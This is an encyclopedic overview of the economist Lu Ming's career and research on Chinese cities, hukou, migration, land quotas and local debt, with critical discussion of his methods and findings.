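# Lu Ming: the career, research and public views of a Chinese economist of cities and labor

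## Training and early research at Fudan University, to 2012

Lu Ming (陆铭, born 1973) is a Chinese economist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who studies cities, migration and labor markets. Chinese readers know him mainly for arguing that China should let people move to its big coastal cities, and that those cities should give newcomers the same public services as locals. He trained at Fudan University in Shanghai and taught there until the end of 2012, and much of the research behind that argument began in those years.

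### Hukou, land quotas and agglomeration

Hukou, China's household registration system, ties many public services to the place where a person is registered. In *How Urban Segregation Distorts Chinese Migrants' Consumption?*, Chen, Lu and Zhong (2015) describe it as a status inherited at birth that affects access to everything from discounted bus passes to public schools. People can work in another city without local registration, but they need official approval to transfer their registration. That rule dates from a 1958 regulation, according to *发展主义政府与城市落户门槛* (2015), a study of cities' conditions for granting local hukou. City governments now set those conditions. People from the countryside usually qualify through a university degree, a home purchase, a civil service job, army service, or the loss of farmland to government expropriation. Local hukou is hardest to obtain in the biggest cities.

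In Chinese usage, a migrant worker is someone who works in a city without its hukou, usually a person from the countryside. In the 2007 survey that Chen and colleagues used, 21 percent of the heads of migrant households had a pension and 13 percent had unemployment insurance. A quarter worked in temporary jobs with no written contract, compared with fewer than 5 percent of local household heads. The 2020 census counted 376 million migrants, according to Shen and Zhang (2024) in *Economic Development and Social Integration of Migrants in China*. The rules have loosened over time. In *户籍制度改革对城镇居民家庭消费的影响*, an article on hukou reform and household spending, Mao, Wang and Zhang describe a 2014 instruction to localities to relax their conditions and a 2024 Communist Party pledge to provide basic services where people live.

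The central government limits how much farmland can be converted to building land, largely to protect grain production. It divides the allowance among the provinces, which divide theirs among cities and counties. Each locality's annual share is its construction land quota. A growing city that has used up its quota cannot legally build on more farmland that year, however high its land prices, while a county that is losing people may have quota it hardly needs. In 2011 Lu published an article on reallocating these quotas across regions, and he later measured how the geographic distribution of land supply affected housing prices and wages.

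Agglomeration, the concentration of people and firms in one place, raises productivity, partly because employers find workers with the right skills sooner and people learn from others in their trade. In *中国的城市化和城市体系调整*, a review of research on urbanization, Lu, Xiang and Chen (2011) argued that China should not give up these gains, and that its people would concentrate further in large cities, above all in the east. They argued that this would eventually even out income per head between regions. That result depends on migration, which leaves fewer people to share the income of the poorer regions. If hukou restrictions keep people from following the jobs, output becomes more concentrated than the population.

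### From wage bargaining to the urban-rural divide

Lu entered Fudan in 1991, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's profile *LU Ming*. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics in 1996 and a doctorate in 2001, then joined the economics department. His curriculum vitae, Fudan University's *陆铭简历* (2024), lists his promotion to associate professor in December 2003 and an early promotion to full professor in November 2007. From September 2011 to July 2012 he was at Harvard University and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, through the American government's Fulbright academic exchange program.

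His dissertation was about how bargaining over wages and employment affects economic efficiency. It won a national prize for doctoral dissertations in 2004, the year he published a book applying the theory to China's two-track labor market, in which state firms set pay and staffing under government control while other firms had more freedom. In the simplest textbook model, a firm takes the market wage as given and hires until another worker would add less revenue than the wage. In a bargaining model, the parties divide a surplus, and the outcome depends on what each could get without an agreement.

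In a 2003 article that illustrates this approach, *为何改革没有提高国有企业的相对劳动生产率*, Lu asked why output per worker in state firms kept falling further behind the rest of the economy after two decades of reform. In his model of a state firm whose wages and employment are still regulated, measures that economists usually recommend, such as paying managers a higher fixed salary or a larger share of profits, can hold back restructuring. The state sector's share of output was also shrinking much faster than its share of jobs, which gave the government more reason to use these firms to maintain social stability. Lu concluded that reform could not succeed without deregulation. The model shows that regulation could produce the widening gap, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap regulation did produce.

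Lu's dissertation prize made him eligible for a Ministry of Education grant, which funded his project on geography, policy and regional development from 2005 to 2009. This new subject was related to his earlier work, because hukou also splits workers into groups with different terms of employment. *十字路口的中国*, a survey of China's development that Lu wrote with Wang, Zhang and colleagues, describes the division between city and countryside as one of the basic features that reform had left in place. It argues that such features helped the country accumulate capital early on but widened income gaps later.

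Chen Zhao, Lu's most frequent collaborator, was another co-author of the survey. The two had published together since 1998, when they wrote on gradual reform of the employment system, and went on to write a microeconomics textbook and several books on regional development. In *平等与增长携手并进* (2007), Lu, Chen and Yang Zhenzhen applied the bargaining idea to geography. They modeled two parties who could gain by specializing, where workers in the high-skill sector learn on the job. The less skilled party may enter that sector against its comparative advantage, because the experience improves its bargaining position when the two later divide the gains from trade. This choice is rational for that party but can lower total output. They applied the model to trade between countries, the division of labor within a household, and regions of one country.

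### The income gap between city and countryside

In 2011 China's urban income per head was 21,810 yuan, compared with 6,977 yuan in the countryside. Lu and Chen Zhao had studied the causes of the urban-rural gap in a 2004 article in the Chinese journal *Economic Research* and in an English counterpart, *Urbanization, Urban-Biased Policies, and Urban-Rural Inequality in China, 1987-2001* (2006). They suspected that economic policy favoring city residents was a cause, and tested this with panel data, which followed China's provinces from 1987 to 2001.

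Urbanization significantly narrowed the urban-rural income gap, while migration between provinces, opening to foreign trade and government participation in the economy widened it. The composition of public spending also affected the gap. The migration result complicates the case for freer movement. One possible explanation is that more productive villagers were more likely to leave, which lowered the average income of those who stayed, but provincial totals don't show who moved.

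Provincial panel data is also not enough to prove that urbanization narrowed the urban-rural gap, because something else may have driven both. In *Urbanization and Urban-Rural Inequality in China*, Lin and Chen suggest that a government strategy of building up heavy industry leads to both less urbanization and more inequality. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of urbanization is an effect of that strategy. That would still count against the old policies, but it would weaken the case that the gap will close simply because more people live in cities.

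### Why provinces protect their own markets

Chinese provinces have a history of shielding local firms from competitors elsewhere in the country, though economists broadly agree that this wastes the advantages of a large market. In *中国经济增长如何持续发挥规模效应？* (2007), Chen, Gui and colleagues, including Lu and Chen Zhao, found that opening to foreign trade at first worsened the division of the home market and eased it only at higher levels of openness. To explain why provinces kept protecting local firms, Lu and Chen asked in *分割市场的经济增长* (2009), whose English title begins "Fragmented Growth", whether a province that closes itself off grows faster.

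They inferred trade barriers from prices because the barriers are hard to observe directly. Suppose moving a good between two provinces uses up a fraction c of its value. Traders will ship it only if the price at the destination, less that loss, exceeds the price at the origin. The ratio of the two prices can therefore vary between 1 − c and 1/(1 − c) without prompting trade. Official barriers and bad roads both raise c, which widens this range.

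Lu and Chen used retail price indexes for nine classes of goods, including grain, clothing, medicines and fuel, in 28 provinces from 1985 to 2001. For each of 61 pairs of neighboring provinces, they calculated the absolute difference in price growth for each good. They then subtracted that year's average difference for the good across all pairs, since some goods, such as grain, have volatile prices everywhere. They used the variance of the results across the nine goods to measure how divided the two markets were. A province's score was the average across its pairings with its neighbors, which were Jiangsu and Zhejiang in Shanghai's case. By this measure, the national market had become more integrated, especially in the 1990s.

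They then related growth in GDP per head to the previous year's score, S, and its square. The controls included schooling, trade, inflation, government spending and income level, and a separate constant for each province absorbed its lasting peculiarities. The main estimate was:

growth = 8.313 S − 5.317 S² + other terms

Growth rises with S until S reaches about 0.78 (8.313 / (2 × 5.317)), then falls. Of the 420 observations, each covering one province in one year, 408 lay below this peak, where slightly more protection was associated with faster local growth. Using scores from two to four years earlier gave similar results, although at two years the squared term was too imprecise to establish the downturn. The local gain was also larger in provinces that traded more with other countries. Lu and Chen interpreted this as substitution, since a province that can reach a large market abroad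 has less need of customers in neighboring provinces.

They called the result a prisoner's dilemma. Each province does better by protecting its market whatever the others do, but when all of them do so, they all lose the benefits of scale. They argued that the way out was for the central government to coordinate the provinces, for officials to intervene less, and for private firms that had outgrown a single province to oppose protection.

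Using past scores makes it less likely that growth was causing the barriers, but changing local conditions could still have affected both. A flood that raises grain prices in one province also raises its score, even without protectionism. The dilemma depends on a national loss that comes from theory, because regressions that compare provinces do not estimate what would happen if all of them opened at once. Other researchers disagreed about the facts. Sandra Poncet, using prices for seven farm products, had found that divided markets hurt growth. Chen and Zhang (2009), in *中国地区相对价格收敛与国内市场整合*, a study of price convergence across 31 provinces, found that foreign trade promoted integration at home. The claim that openness encourages protectionism is therefore less well supported than the finding that price gaps and local growth were associated.

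### What migrants spend

Household consumption was only 34 percent of China's GDP in 2011, compared with 57 percent in India and 60 percent in Brazil. Lu, Chen Binkai of the Central University of Finance and Economics and the economist Zhong Ninghua suspected that hukou was part of the reason. Migrants with little insurance and insecure jobs save in case of bad luck. Most expect to return home eventually, where incomes are much lower, so they expect to earn less over a lifetime than locals on the same wage. Migrants who may soon move also buy less household equipment.

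The work first appeared in Chinese in 2010. *Hukou and Consumption Heterogeneity*, an English working paper by Chen, Lu and Zhong (2012), used a 2002 survey of 6,784 urban and 1,966 migrant households. Migrants consumed 30.7 percent less than urban residents with similar incomes and characteristics, or 24.5 percent less if the part of their remittances that relatives probably spent is included. Chen and colleagues estimated that abolishing hukou would raise consumption by 222 billion yuan, or 1.8 percent of GDP. This estimate assumes that hukou caused the entire 30.7 percent gap and that abolishing it would close the gap completely.

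For the 2015 version in *World Development*, Chen and colleagues used a 2007 survey of nine provinces. They regressed the logarithm of consumption per head on an indicator for migrant households, holding income, education, family size, job type and province constant. They left out housing costs, which the survey measured badly. The coefficient on the indicator was −0.203. The heads of migrant households were 31 years old on average and local heads 49, so Chen and colleagues also paired migrant households with local ones that had a similar predicted chance of being migrants, based on income, age, industry and whether a parent lived in the countryside. This left only 716 of the 4,547 local households, and the coefficient shrank to −0.161.

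They reported these results as a gap of 16 to 20 percent. Because the coefficients are differences in logarithms, the exact figures are about 15 and 18 percent. Allowing for remittances made a larger difference, cutting the reported gap to between 8.7 and 10.8 percent. This lower range is the better guide to national consumption, since remittances spent by a family in the village are still consumption.

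Two further comparisons are evidence that hukou itself is responsible for the gap. The gap was widest in Shanghai, where registration was hardest to get, with a coefficient of −0.463, and after matching it was not statistically significant in inland cities. However, Shanghai differs from inland cities in many other ways, and the matched inland comparison used 55 local households. Chen and colleagues also tested whether rural habits explained the difference by comparing migrants with city residents who had been born in the countryside and had gained an urban hukou through army service or land expropriation, which depend less on talent than a degree does. Migrants still consumed about 21 percent less than this group after matching, but matching left only 27 households in the group.

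Matching can balance only the traits that a survey records, and Chen and colleagues never observed the same household before and after it obtained a local hukou. Wen, Paudel and colleagues (2021) again found that hukou segregation held migrants' consumption below that of urban residents. Their paper, *Urban segregation and consumption inequality*, combined the 2007 survey with one from 2017 and used a statistical method meant to reduce bias from unrecorded traits.

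## The move to Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the case for big cities, 2013 to 2016

In January 2013 Lu moved to Shanghai Jiao Tong University as a distinguished professor at its Antai College of Economics and Management. His Fudan post became a guest professorship, according to his curriculum vitae. The same month he joined the Shanghai committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body. Over the next four years he drew on his research on regions to argue publicly that people in different parts of China can reach similar incomes if they are free to move to where output is concentrated.

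### Balance per head

A government that wants balanced regions can aim for similar total output in each region or for similar income per person. Lu favors the second goal and thinks the first is unattainable. In his 2011 article on reallocating land quotas, *建设用地使用权跨区域再配置*, he pointed out that by 2007 more than half of Japan's people lived in the metropolitan areas around Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka, and that output was even more concentrated. China's geography also favors concentration, because its big ports all lie in the east, while the United States, Canada and India have ports on both sides of the country.

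Suppose region A makes 70 of a country's 100 units of output and region B makes 30. Each region starts with 50 people, and then 20 people move from B to A.

| | Income per head in A | Income per head in B | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 70 / 50 = 1.4 | 30 / 50 = 0.6 | 100 |
| After, if each region's output stays fixed | 70 / 70 = 1 | 30 / 30 = 1 | 100 |
| After, if each region's output per head stays fixed | 98 / 70 = 1.4 | 18 / 30 = 0.6 | 116 |

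If the regions' shares of output are fixed, output per person becomes equal across them. But this assumes that the 20 people produced nothing in B and add nothing in A. The last row instead assumes that everyone produces the average for the region where they live. The movers then more than double their income and the country grows richer, but the gap in output per person between the regions stays the same.

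Lu's case for convergence therefore depends on the people who stay behind, who each have more land and other natural resources to work with once others leave. Crowding also raises rents and wages in A, which eventually pushes some manufacturing out. Agglomeration has the opposite effect, because A may become more productive as it grows. With the shares fixed, average income in A falls from 1.4 to 1, which is why richer regions might resist migration.

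China's regional gaps had widened during three decades of reform, despite heavy migration. Lu's explanation was that skilled workers could move more freely than less skilled ones. Skilled workers could get a local hukou fairly easily, or earned enough to do without one, so they gathered in the east and their incomes rose faster there. Less skilled workers faced the full set of barriers. He conceded that it would be very hard to measure how much these barriers had contributed to the gaps.

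He showed that people had concentrated less than output. From 1990 to 2006 Chinese cities differed more in GDP than in population, and the gap grew. The cities were also unusually similar in size. On a Gini index, where 0 means that all cities are the same size and a value near 1 means that a few hold almost everyone, China scored 0.43 in 2000, compared with 0.54 for the United States and 0.65 for both Japan and Brazil.

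In *破解效率与平衡的冲突* (2014), Lu and Xiang Kuanhu contrasted "moving people" with "moving money", which means sending funds and land quotas to poorer regions to even out total output. They argued that China's reliance on moving money for more than a decade had slowed efficiency gains and created risky debts, and that the country should combine it with freer migration. Lu did not expect incomes to become fully equal, since some people will accept lower pay to avoid a big city's crowding and pollution. In a 2023 interview with the newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, he said that China was already moving toward smaller gaps in GDP per head even as its economy concentrated.

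### City size and the chance of having a job

Balance per head requires big cities to have work for newcomers, including those with little schooling. In *Inclusive Urban Employment*, Gao, Lu and Sato (2015) asked whether a person is more likely to have a job in a larger city. They used probit models, which estimate how various factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome such as having a job. They had published a Chinese version of the paper in 2012.

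A simple comparison of cities could mislead, because plentiful jobs attract people and can make a city larger. To get around this reverse causation, Gao and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects a city's present size but has no other connection with employment there today. They chose population growth under the planned economy, when the government directed migration. Cities that grew quickly then still tend to be larger, but job seekers didn't cause that growth because people could not choose where to live.

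They estimated that a 1 percent increase in city size raises a person's chance of having a job by 0.044 to 0.050 percentage points. If the relationship holds over larger differences, living in a city twice the size would raise the chance by 3 to 3.5 points. By their estimate, the least skilled workers benefit most, yet hukou rules in the biggest cities favor graduates and shut these workers out.

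The instrument works only if planned-era growth has no other effect on employment today. This may not hold, because planners sent people to the cities where they built factories, railways and universities, which may still help or hurt the local job market. Migration could also inflate the result. Migrants who fail to find work in an expensive city often go home, so a survey of the city's residents misses them.

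Tian Ye and Li Ping found a similar pattern by a different method. In *中国城市就业吸纳能力及其影响因素研究* (2014), they calculated how much employment rose with output in 286 cities and found that growth created more jobs in larger cities and in the east. But productivity tended to grow more slowly in cities where employment responded more strongly to output.

### How land quotas raised wages in the east

In 2003 the central government began giving inland regions a larger share of construction land quotas to support their development, but migrants kept moving to the coast. Lu, Zhang Hang and Liang Wenquan studied the consequences in a 2015 article in *Social Sciences in China* and in an English counterpart, "Housing Prices Raise Wages" (Liang, Lu and Zhang, 2016).

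Liang and colleagues argued that a tighter land supply makes housing in eastern cities more expensive, so employers there must pay more to attract and keep workers. Using data on cities from 2001 to 2010, they tried to isolate the effect of housing prices on wages. Since higher wages also push up housing prices, they used only the variation in prices that they could predict from land supply per head. They also separately analyzed cities along the border between the eastern and inland regions, because neighboring cities on either side have similar locations but were treated differently.

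They found that the quota policy had caused housing prices to rise rapidly and raised wages in cities with restricted land supply, most of them in the east. They concluded that the policy had made the Chinese economy less competitive. Workers may not have been better off, because some of their extra pay went to housing.

Land supply per head is an imperfect instrument. Less land also means fewer sites for factories, which could change wages directly by reducing the demand for labor. Rising wages, in turn, attract people to a city, which lowers its land per head even if its quota stays the same. The border comparison deals with differences in geography better than with these problems.

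*Place-based Land Policy and Spatial Misallocation* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2024), which Lu co-wrote, later found that the policy lowered productivity in the east relative to inland regions. In the paper's model of the whole economy, where people can migrate, land is limited and concentration raises productivity, the policy caused substantial losses of national output. A summary on VoxChina, a website about research on the Chinese economy, adds that the policy seemed to narrow the gap in regional output but hurt workers from poorer regions, many of whom it was supposed to help, by making it harder for them to move.

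### Trading quotas across provinces

Lu had already proposed a remedy in the 2011 article. He measured land productivity as the yearly output of industry and services per square kilometer of built-up area, in up to 286 cities from 1990 to 2006. He related this to each city's distance from the nearest of Hong Kong, Shanghai and Tianjin. In 2006, cities about 500 kilometers from the nearest of these ports produced about 350 million yuan per square kilometer, compared with about 700 million in cities beside one.

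For quotas, the more useful question is what happens when a city expands. Lu's estimates imply that doubling a city's built-up area changes its land productivity, in units of 10,000 yuan per square kilometer, by

4,450 − 1,521d + 123d² − 3.5d³

where d is the distance to the port in hundreds of kilometers. Close to a port the gain is about 44.5 million yuan. It falls to zero a little beyond 400 kilometers by this formula (Lu put the limit at 450), and farther inland expansion lowers average productivity. These are averages, and Lu allowed that some regional centers in the interior could still gain from growing.

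A city's distance from a port does not change, so Lu could not give each city its own constant, as he and Chen Zhao had done for provinces in their study of local protection. He controlled for population density, investment, government spending and other traits, but other differences between coast and interior could still distort the estimates. The results for single years also varied, and those for 2004 and 2005 were not statistically significant.

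Chongqing and Chengdu were already experimenting with a limited trade in the right to build on farmland. As Chen and Lu described it in *Ensuring Efficiency and Equality in China's Urbanization and Regional Development Strategy* (2012), one district could build on more farmland if it paid another to restore an equal area to agriculture. These exchanges had to stay within the municipality, but Lu wanted to allow them between provinces. Under his proposal, migrants could choose to give up their homestead, the plot on which a rural family builds its house. The village would turn it back into farmland, and the city where the migrant worked would buy the right to build on the same area of land. In return, the migrant would receive hukou, social security and public services in that city. Lu also proposed that officials in regions losing population be judged mainly on GDP per head, because a fall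 in total output would otherwise count against them.

Li Xiaofan modeled this kind of trade in *人地匹配视角下我国住宅用地供给的空间效率分析* (2023). In the model, letting big cities that were short of residential land buy quota from smaller ones greatly improved the distribution of economic activity. Li noted that the central leadership had called in 2020 for exploring a national mechanism for such trades.

A common objection to the proposal is that migrants who trade away their homesteads lose their insurance, since they no longer have a house and a plot to return to if they lose their city jobs. In *城乡建设用地增减挂钩政策与城乡收入差距* (2024), Huang Kainan, Zhang Jiwu and Qiao Yuanbo credit the separate rural land system with guaranteeing villagers a place to live and stabilizing the economy. Using provincial data from 2000 to 2016, they also found that official schemes that let cities expand in exchange for restored farmland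 raised both urban and rural incomes. Urban incomes rose more, which increased the urban-rural income ratio in pilot provinces by 0.125, to 2.82. In Chongqing, which combined land exchange with measures to raise rural productivity, the ratio fell by 0.261, to 3.04.

Lu's answer is that migrants would give up their land voluntarily and get urban social security in return. This meets the objection if the urban benefits are as dependable as the land. Few migrants in the survey behind his consumption study had unemployment insurance, so a city would have to provide much more than most of them then received. Selling the land would also be hard to reverse, which makes it riskier for older migrants and those in unstable jobs.

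### The Paulson memorandum

In August 2015 the Paulson Institute, an American think tank that focuses on relations with China, published Lu's policy memorandum *Myths and Realities of China's Urbanization*, written for readers outside economics. Lu (2015) argued that three mistaken beliefs had led the government to direct urbanization by administrative control: that urbanization uses up farmland, that cities must become worse places to live as they grow, and that the state cannot afford full hukou reform.

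He replied to concerns about farmland that people need less land in dense cities than in villages, but that migrants take up land in both places because they cannot settle in the city and so keep their rural houses. His solution, according to *5 Things to Know*, the Paulson Institute's summary of the memorandum, was again to let migrants exchange their homesteads. His 2011 figures also suggest that the location of growth matters. Between 1990 and 2006, built-up area grew by 8.6 percent a year in both western and eastern cities, but the non-agricultural population grew by 3.4 percent a year in the west and 6.8 percent in the east.

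Lu accepted that big cities have congestion and pollution, but argued that governments could limit both by forecasting population growth and building enough infrastructure, instead of using hukou to keep people out. *治理城市病* (2019), which he wrote with Li Jiewei and Han Libin, found that population growth had not caused serious pollution or congestion. If that is right, cities that restrict their populations give up growth for little improvement in daily life.

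Lu argued that public services have economies of scale. A large city can spread the expense of a hospital or a transport system over more users, so adding migrants costs less than officials assume. This doesn't settle who should pay, because the receiving city bears much of the expense while some of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. In a companion memorandum, *渐进的、破冰的全面户籍改革* (2014), Kam Wing Chan, a geographer at the University of Washington, also supported comprehensive reform but thought it had to be gradual, since 230 million people were living in cities and towns without local hukou.

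Lu made five recommendations:

- Extend hukou reform from smaller cities to large and very large ones. Access should go to people who come for work, and not only for public services.
- Allocate construction land quotas to the places where workers are moving.
- Redirect central transfers from productive investment to public services, so that fewer people have to move just to find a decent school or clinic.
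- Give growth and tax revenue less weight in officials' evaluations, because some regions will grow more slowly once their workers can leave.
- Make better use of planning in metropolitan areas and city centers.

The recommendations depend on one another. A city that admits more migrants without more land will have higher rents, and a county judged on total output will try to keep its workers.

### *Great Nation Needs Bigger City* and the official plan

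Lu brought these arguments together for general readers in *Great Nation Needs Bigger City*, which Shanghai People's Publishing House released in July 2016. The Chinese edition's subtitle refers to unity, development and balance in contemporary China. Lu called for an end to restrictions on movement within the country and for the development of big cities. He wanted markets to determine where people and capital go, and the government to concentrate on what markets do not supply well, such as infrastructure and public services. The book won the National Library of China's Wenjin Book Award in 2017, and his curriculum vitae lists two further prizes, a China think tank award in 2018 and a China soft science award in 2019.

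The book's main case is Shanghai, whose development Lu used to analyze what a big city offers individuals, communities and the nation. On August 22, 2016, the city government published a draft master plan that set a population target of 25 million for 2040 and required construction land to shrink. Shanghai already had more than 24 million residents. In a magazine column that September, Lu objected that planners cannot sensibly fix the size of such a city in isolation, because it depends on the population of the whole country. He again proposed letting eastern cities buy quota from inland provinces.

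Shanghai's cap was consistent with national policy. In March 2014 the central government had issued the New-Type Urbanization Plan for 2014 to 2020, which aimed to raise the urban share of the population from 54 to 60 percent. It called for strict control of the largest cities and steered migrants toward small and medium-sized ones. Yukon Huang, an economist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticized this part of the plan in a *Financial Times* article, *Let China's Cities Flourish Free From Central Control* (Huang, 2014). He noted that the government intended to give 100 million migrants urban residency status by 2020, which would leave more than 200 million city residents without it, especially in the largest cities. He saw the plan as a compromise between the largest cities, many of which did not want more people, and smaller ones, which did. Some of the smaller cities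 had built whole districts that stayed empty.

Yang Xi's *城市规模与城镇化、农民工市民化的经济效应* (2017) summarizes the case for favoring smaller places, which is that big cities have limited farmland, environmental capacity and public services, while smaller towns need less money for construction and can settle migrants more easily. In Yang's quantitative model, urbanization raised GDP and wages more in larger cities, as Lu would expect, but it improved rural workers' welfare most in cities of 1 to 3 million people. Granting migrants full local status in cities of under 3 million people reduced GDP and real wages in the model, which counts against the official approach.

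Two studies of productivity support larger cities in general but also raise doubts about whether the very largest should keep growing. Chen Jie and Zhou Qian found, in *中国城市规模和产业结构对城市劳动生产率的协同效应研究* (2016), that output per worker in 281 cities rose with city size and then fell. A few of the largest cities showed early signs of being too big, while the great majority of medium-sized ones were still too small. Wang Zhiyong, in *城市规模与劳动生产率*, put the turning point for cities dominated by services at 2 to 2.3 million people in the urban districts, far below the size of Shanghai.

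However, restrictions on migration also do harm, so a turning point in average productivity does not by itself justify keeping people out. *机会增长、劳动力流动约束与城市包容性就业* (2024) studies the policy of strictly controlling megacity populations. It compares changes in the cities under control with changes elsewhere, and concludes that the policy reduced the variety of occupations and that restricting migration lowered workers' wages and made them less likely to take part in the labor market.

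## City centers, services and policy advice, 2017 to 2026

Chinese local governments build roads and housing largely with borrowed money. When the central government steers land toward places that people are leaving, those places can end up with both debt and empty buildings. Lu studied this problem in a series of papers on new towns, planned districts that local governments build outside the existing city. The papers are a good example of what he calls spatial political economy, which combines the economics of location with the incentives of central and local government.

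### New towns and local debt

In *中国经济的症结是空间错配* (2019), an article on the misallocation of resources across regions, Lu looked to officials' incentives to explain why a government would build a district for hundreds of thousands of people in a city that is losing residents. The economics of location explains why exporters gather near ports and why service firms need many customers nearby, but it does not explain such a project. Officials' superiors judged them mainly on local growth, investment and tax revenue, so a region that could not compete for firms had good reason to ask the central government for more land and money.

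These regions could also use land to get credit. Local governments could not freely issue bonds in their own name, so they set up companies that borrowed from banks and sold bonds, using land as security. In 2012 the central and western regions received about half of China's new land supply and accounted for about half of these bonds. Lu saw a connection, although similar shares in a single year are weak evidence on their own.

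Lu and his colleagues collected data on about 600 new towns from published plans and local government reports. Construction began to grow rapidly in 2006 and surged after 2009, following a national stimulus program.

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| New towns per city | 2.5 | 2 |
| Planned area (square kilometers) | 114.8 | 40 |
| Planned population | 425,000 | 300,000 |
| Planned density (people per square kilometer) | 8,090 | 6,430 |
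| Distance from the main city (kilometers) | 25 | 13.5 |

A few very large new towns, such as Nanjing's 2,450-square-kilometer Jiangbei New Area, raise the average size. The largest new towns also tend to be less densely populated. Dividing the average planned population by the average area gives about 3,700 people per square kilometer, less than half the average density of the individual towns.

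In *新城之殇* (2017), Chang Chen and Lu related these plans to each city's debt, measured as the bonds of local government companies relative to GDP. According to Lu's 2019 article, low planned density and distance from the old center raised the debt ratio, but only in central and western China. Lu argued that districts built too large and too far out attracted too few people and firms, so output did not keep up with the borrowing.

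In *Density, distance and debt* (2021), Han, Lu and colleagues matched each city's bond data with the new-town data over time. They found that new-town construction explained part of the bond issuance, especially from 2009, and that later new towns were farther out and less dense. Inland cities planned more new towns, borrowed more and paid higher interest. But returns on investment were falling on the coast too, so the inefficiency was not confined to inland cities.

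The link between sparse new towns and debt could partly reflect weak local economies. A city with a small GDP has a higher debt ratio for the same amount of borrowing, and may also have cheap land for a large, distant district. But two other studies support Lu's account. In *人口流入对地方政府债务的影响及空间效应* (2024), Huang Chunyuan and Li Yuanyu found that an inflow of people held down government debt in 280 cities between 2007 and 2018. *How does low density urbanization reduce the financial sustainability*, which uses city data from 2006 to 2015, also links low-density growth to greater fiscal risk.

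The planners Xu Su and Zhao Min argue in *从"反磁力中心"到"区域节点城市"* (2024) that new towns around big cities still draw people and industry out of crowded centers, and that some are becoming regional hubs. This is compatible with Lu's results, which are most unfavorable to sparse new towns in inland regions.

The debts became harder to repay once land sales collapsed. In the first half of 2026, governments across China earned 977.8 billion yuan from selling land-use rights, less than 30 percent of what they earned in the first half of 2021. In *告别卖地依赖，地方如何寻找新财源？* (2026), an interview with the newspaper *Time Weekly*, Lu said some places now sold almost no new land and had idle industrial parks and housing. He added that people expect the state to prevent any local default, which encourages local governments to borrow carelessly.

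### Modeling freer movement

In *城市间要素配置* (2024), published in the journal *Economic Research*, Zhong Yuejun, Xi Xican and Lu estimated what China could gain by letting people and land supply shift toward big cities. They built a spatial general equilibrium model, which represents many cities at once. In such a model, workers choose where to live by weighing wages against living costs and the obstacles to moving, and wages and prices adjust until nobody would gain by moving again.

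Suppose life in a big city is worth 150 to a worker and life at home is worth 100, but hukou rules and other obstacles take away 40 percent of the value of city life. Moving is then worth 90, so the worker stays. If the obstacles shrink by a quarter, so that they take away only 30 percent, moving is worth 105 and the worker goes. As more workers move, city rents rise, which eventually stops the migration.

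Zhong, Xi and Lu divided the economy into services and everything else. They assumed that people spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer, and that big cities have an advantage in producing services. After fitting the model to Chinese cities, they changed the barriers one at a time.

| Change in the model | Services' share of jobs and of GDP | GDP and welfare |
|---|---|---|
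| Barriers to moving to big cities fall by 25 percent | up about 2 points | up about 7 percent |
| Big cities' share of land supply returns to its highest level in the period studied | up 1 point | up about 3 percent |

Easier migration also narrowed the income gap between cities by 7.3 percent, and both changes together produced larger gains. The share of workers employed in services was about 10 percentage points lower in China than in developed countries at a similar stage of development. Easier migration alone would close about a fifth of that difference.

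The model assumes that big cities are better at producing services, which partly explains why services grow in its results. It is therefore more informative about the size of the effect than about its direction. The 25 percent cut is also a change to a number in the model, which does not show which reforms would achieve it or what they would cost.

Wang Lili and Tang Wei estimated in *劳动力流动对城市工资与福利的影响* (2024) that the actual fall in the cost of moving from the countryside to cities between 2005 and 2015 raised national welfare by 4 to 5 percent. Rural people gained a great deal, but low-skilled renters in cities lost. Like Lu, Wang and Tang concluded that land and housing should go where people are moving.

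It may also be possible to raise output and reduce regional inequality without making big cities larger. Li, Ma and Tang (2024), in *Migration and Resource Misallocation in China*, modeled the inefficiencies that firms face when they buy inputs and sell their products. Reducing these inefficiencies would achieve both goals and discourage people from concentrating in large cities.

Provincial borders are another barrier to movement. Zheng, Li and Lu (2025), in *Do Provincial Boundaries Hinder Population Flow in China?*, used 2018 and 2019 data on long-distance coaches to build a monthly index of travel between cities. They found that fewer people traveled between cities in different provinces than geography and cultural differences would predict. The result held when they accounted for direct rail services and checked it against mobile phone data. The border effect was stronger for people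 than for goods, whose movement they measured by truck traffic.

Hukou strongly affected long-term migration but had a fairly limited effect on these short-term flows, which suggests that hukou reform alone would not remove the border effect. Lu and Chen Zhao had earlier explained why provinces protect their markets for goods. The coach data is evidence that provincial administration also reduces travel across provincial borders.

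### *Centripetal City*

Lu's next book for general readers after *Great Nation Needs Bigger City* was *Centripetal City* (向心城市, 2022). It deals with the movement of population toward the coast, toward big cities and toward city centers.

The census evidence is clearest for the first movement, toward the coast. The eastern provinces had 39.9 percent of China's population in 2020, 2.15 percentage points more than in 2010, while the northeast's share fell by 1.2 points to 7 percent. In his 2019 article, Lu traced the coastal movement to the 1990s, when China opened further to trade. Shipping by sea is the cheapest way to export, so factories and jobs grew near the southeastern ports. The northeast had built up its industry in a closed, planned economy and lost its advantage.

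About 2 million more people left the northeast than arrived between the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Newspapers called this decline, but Lu pointed out that the region's GDP per head had grown faster than the national average. He used the case to illustrate balance per head. The illustration is imperfect because, by his own account, government money had also raised growth in poorer regions during those years.

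The second movement includes big inland cities as well as coastal ones, so people who leave a small western city can stay in the west. The third is partly a recommendation about how cities should grow. In *关于服务消费的几个误区及澄清* (2026), an essay on services in the *Economic Observer*, Lu wrote that rapid expansion had greatly reduced the average density of Chinese cities. He blamed planners who favored wide roads, large blocks and few streets. Residents then have to drive to restaurants and shops, and fewer of these businesses can survive.

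A study of Shanghai supports the case for letting demand shape a city's density. *Build up a Metropolis* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) found that land rules had put floor space in the wrong places. In its model, welfare would rise by 6.7 percent if the market determined how land was divided between business and housing, and by another 2.4 percent if the city lifted its height limits.

### The case for county towns

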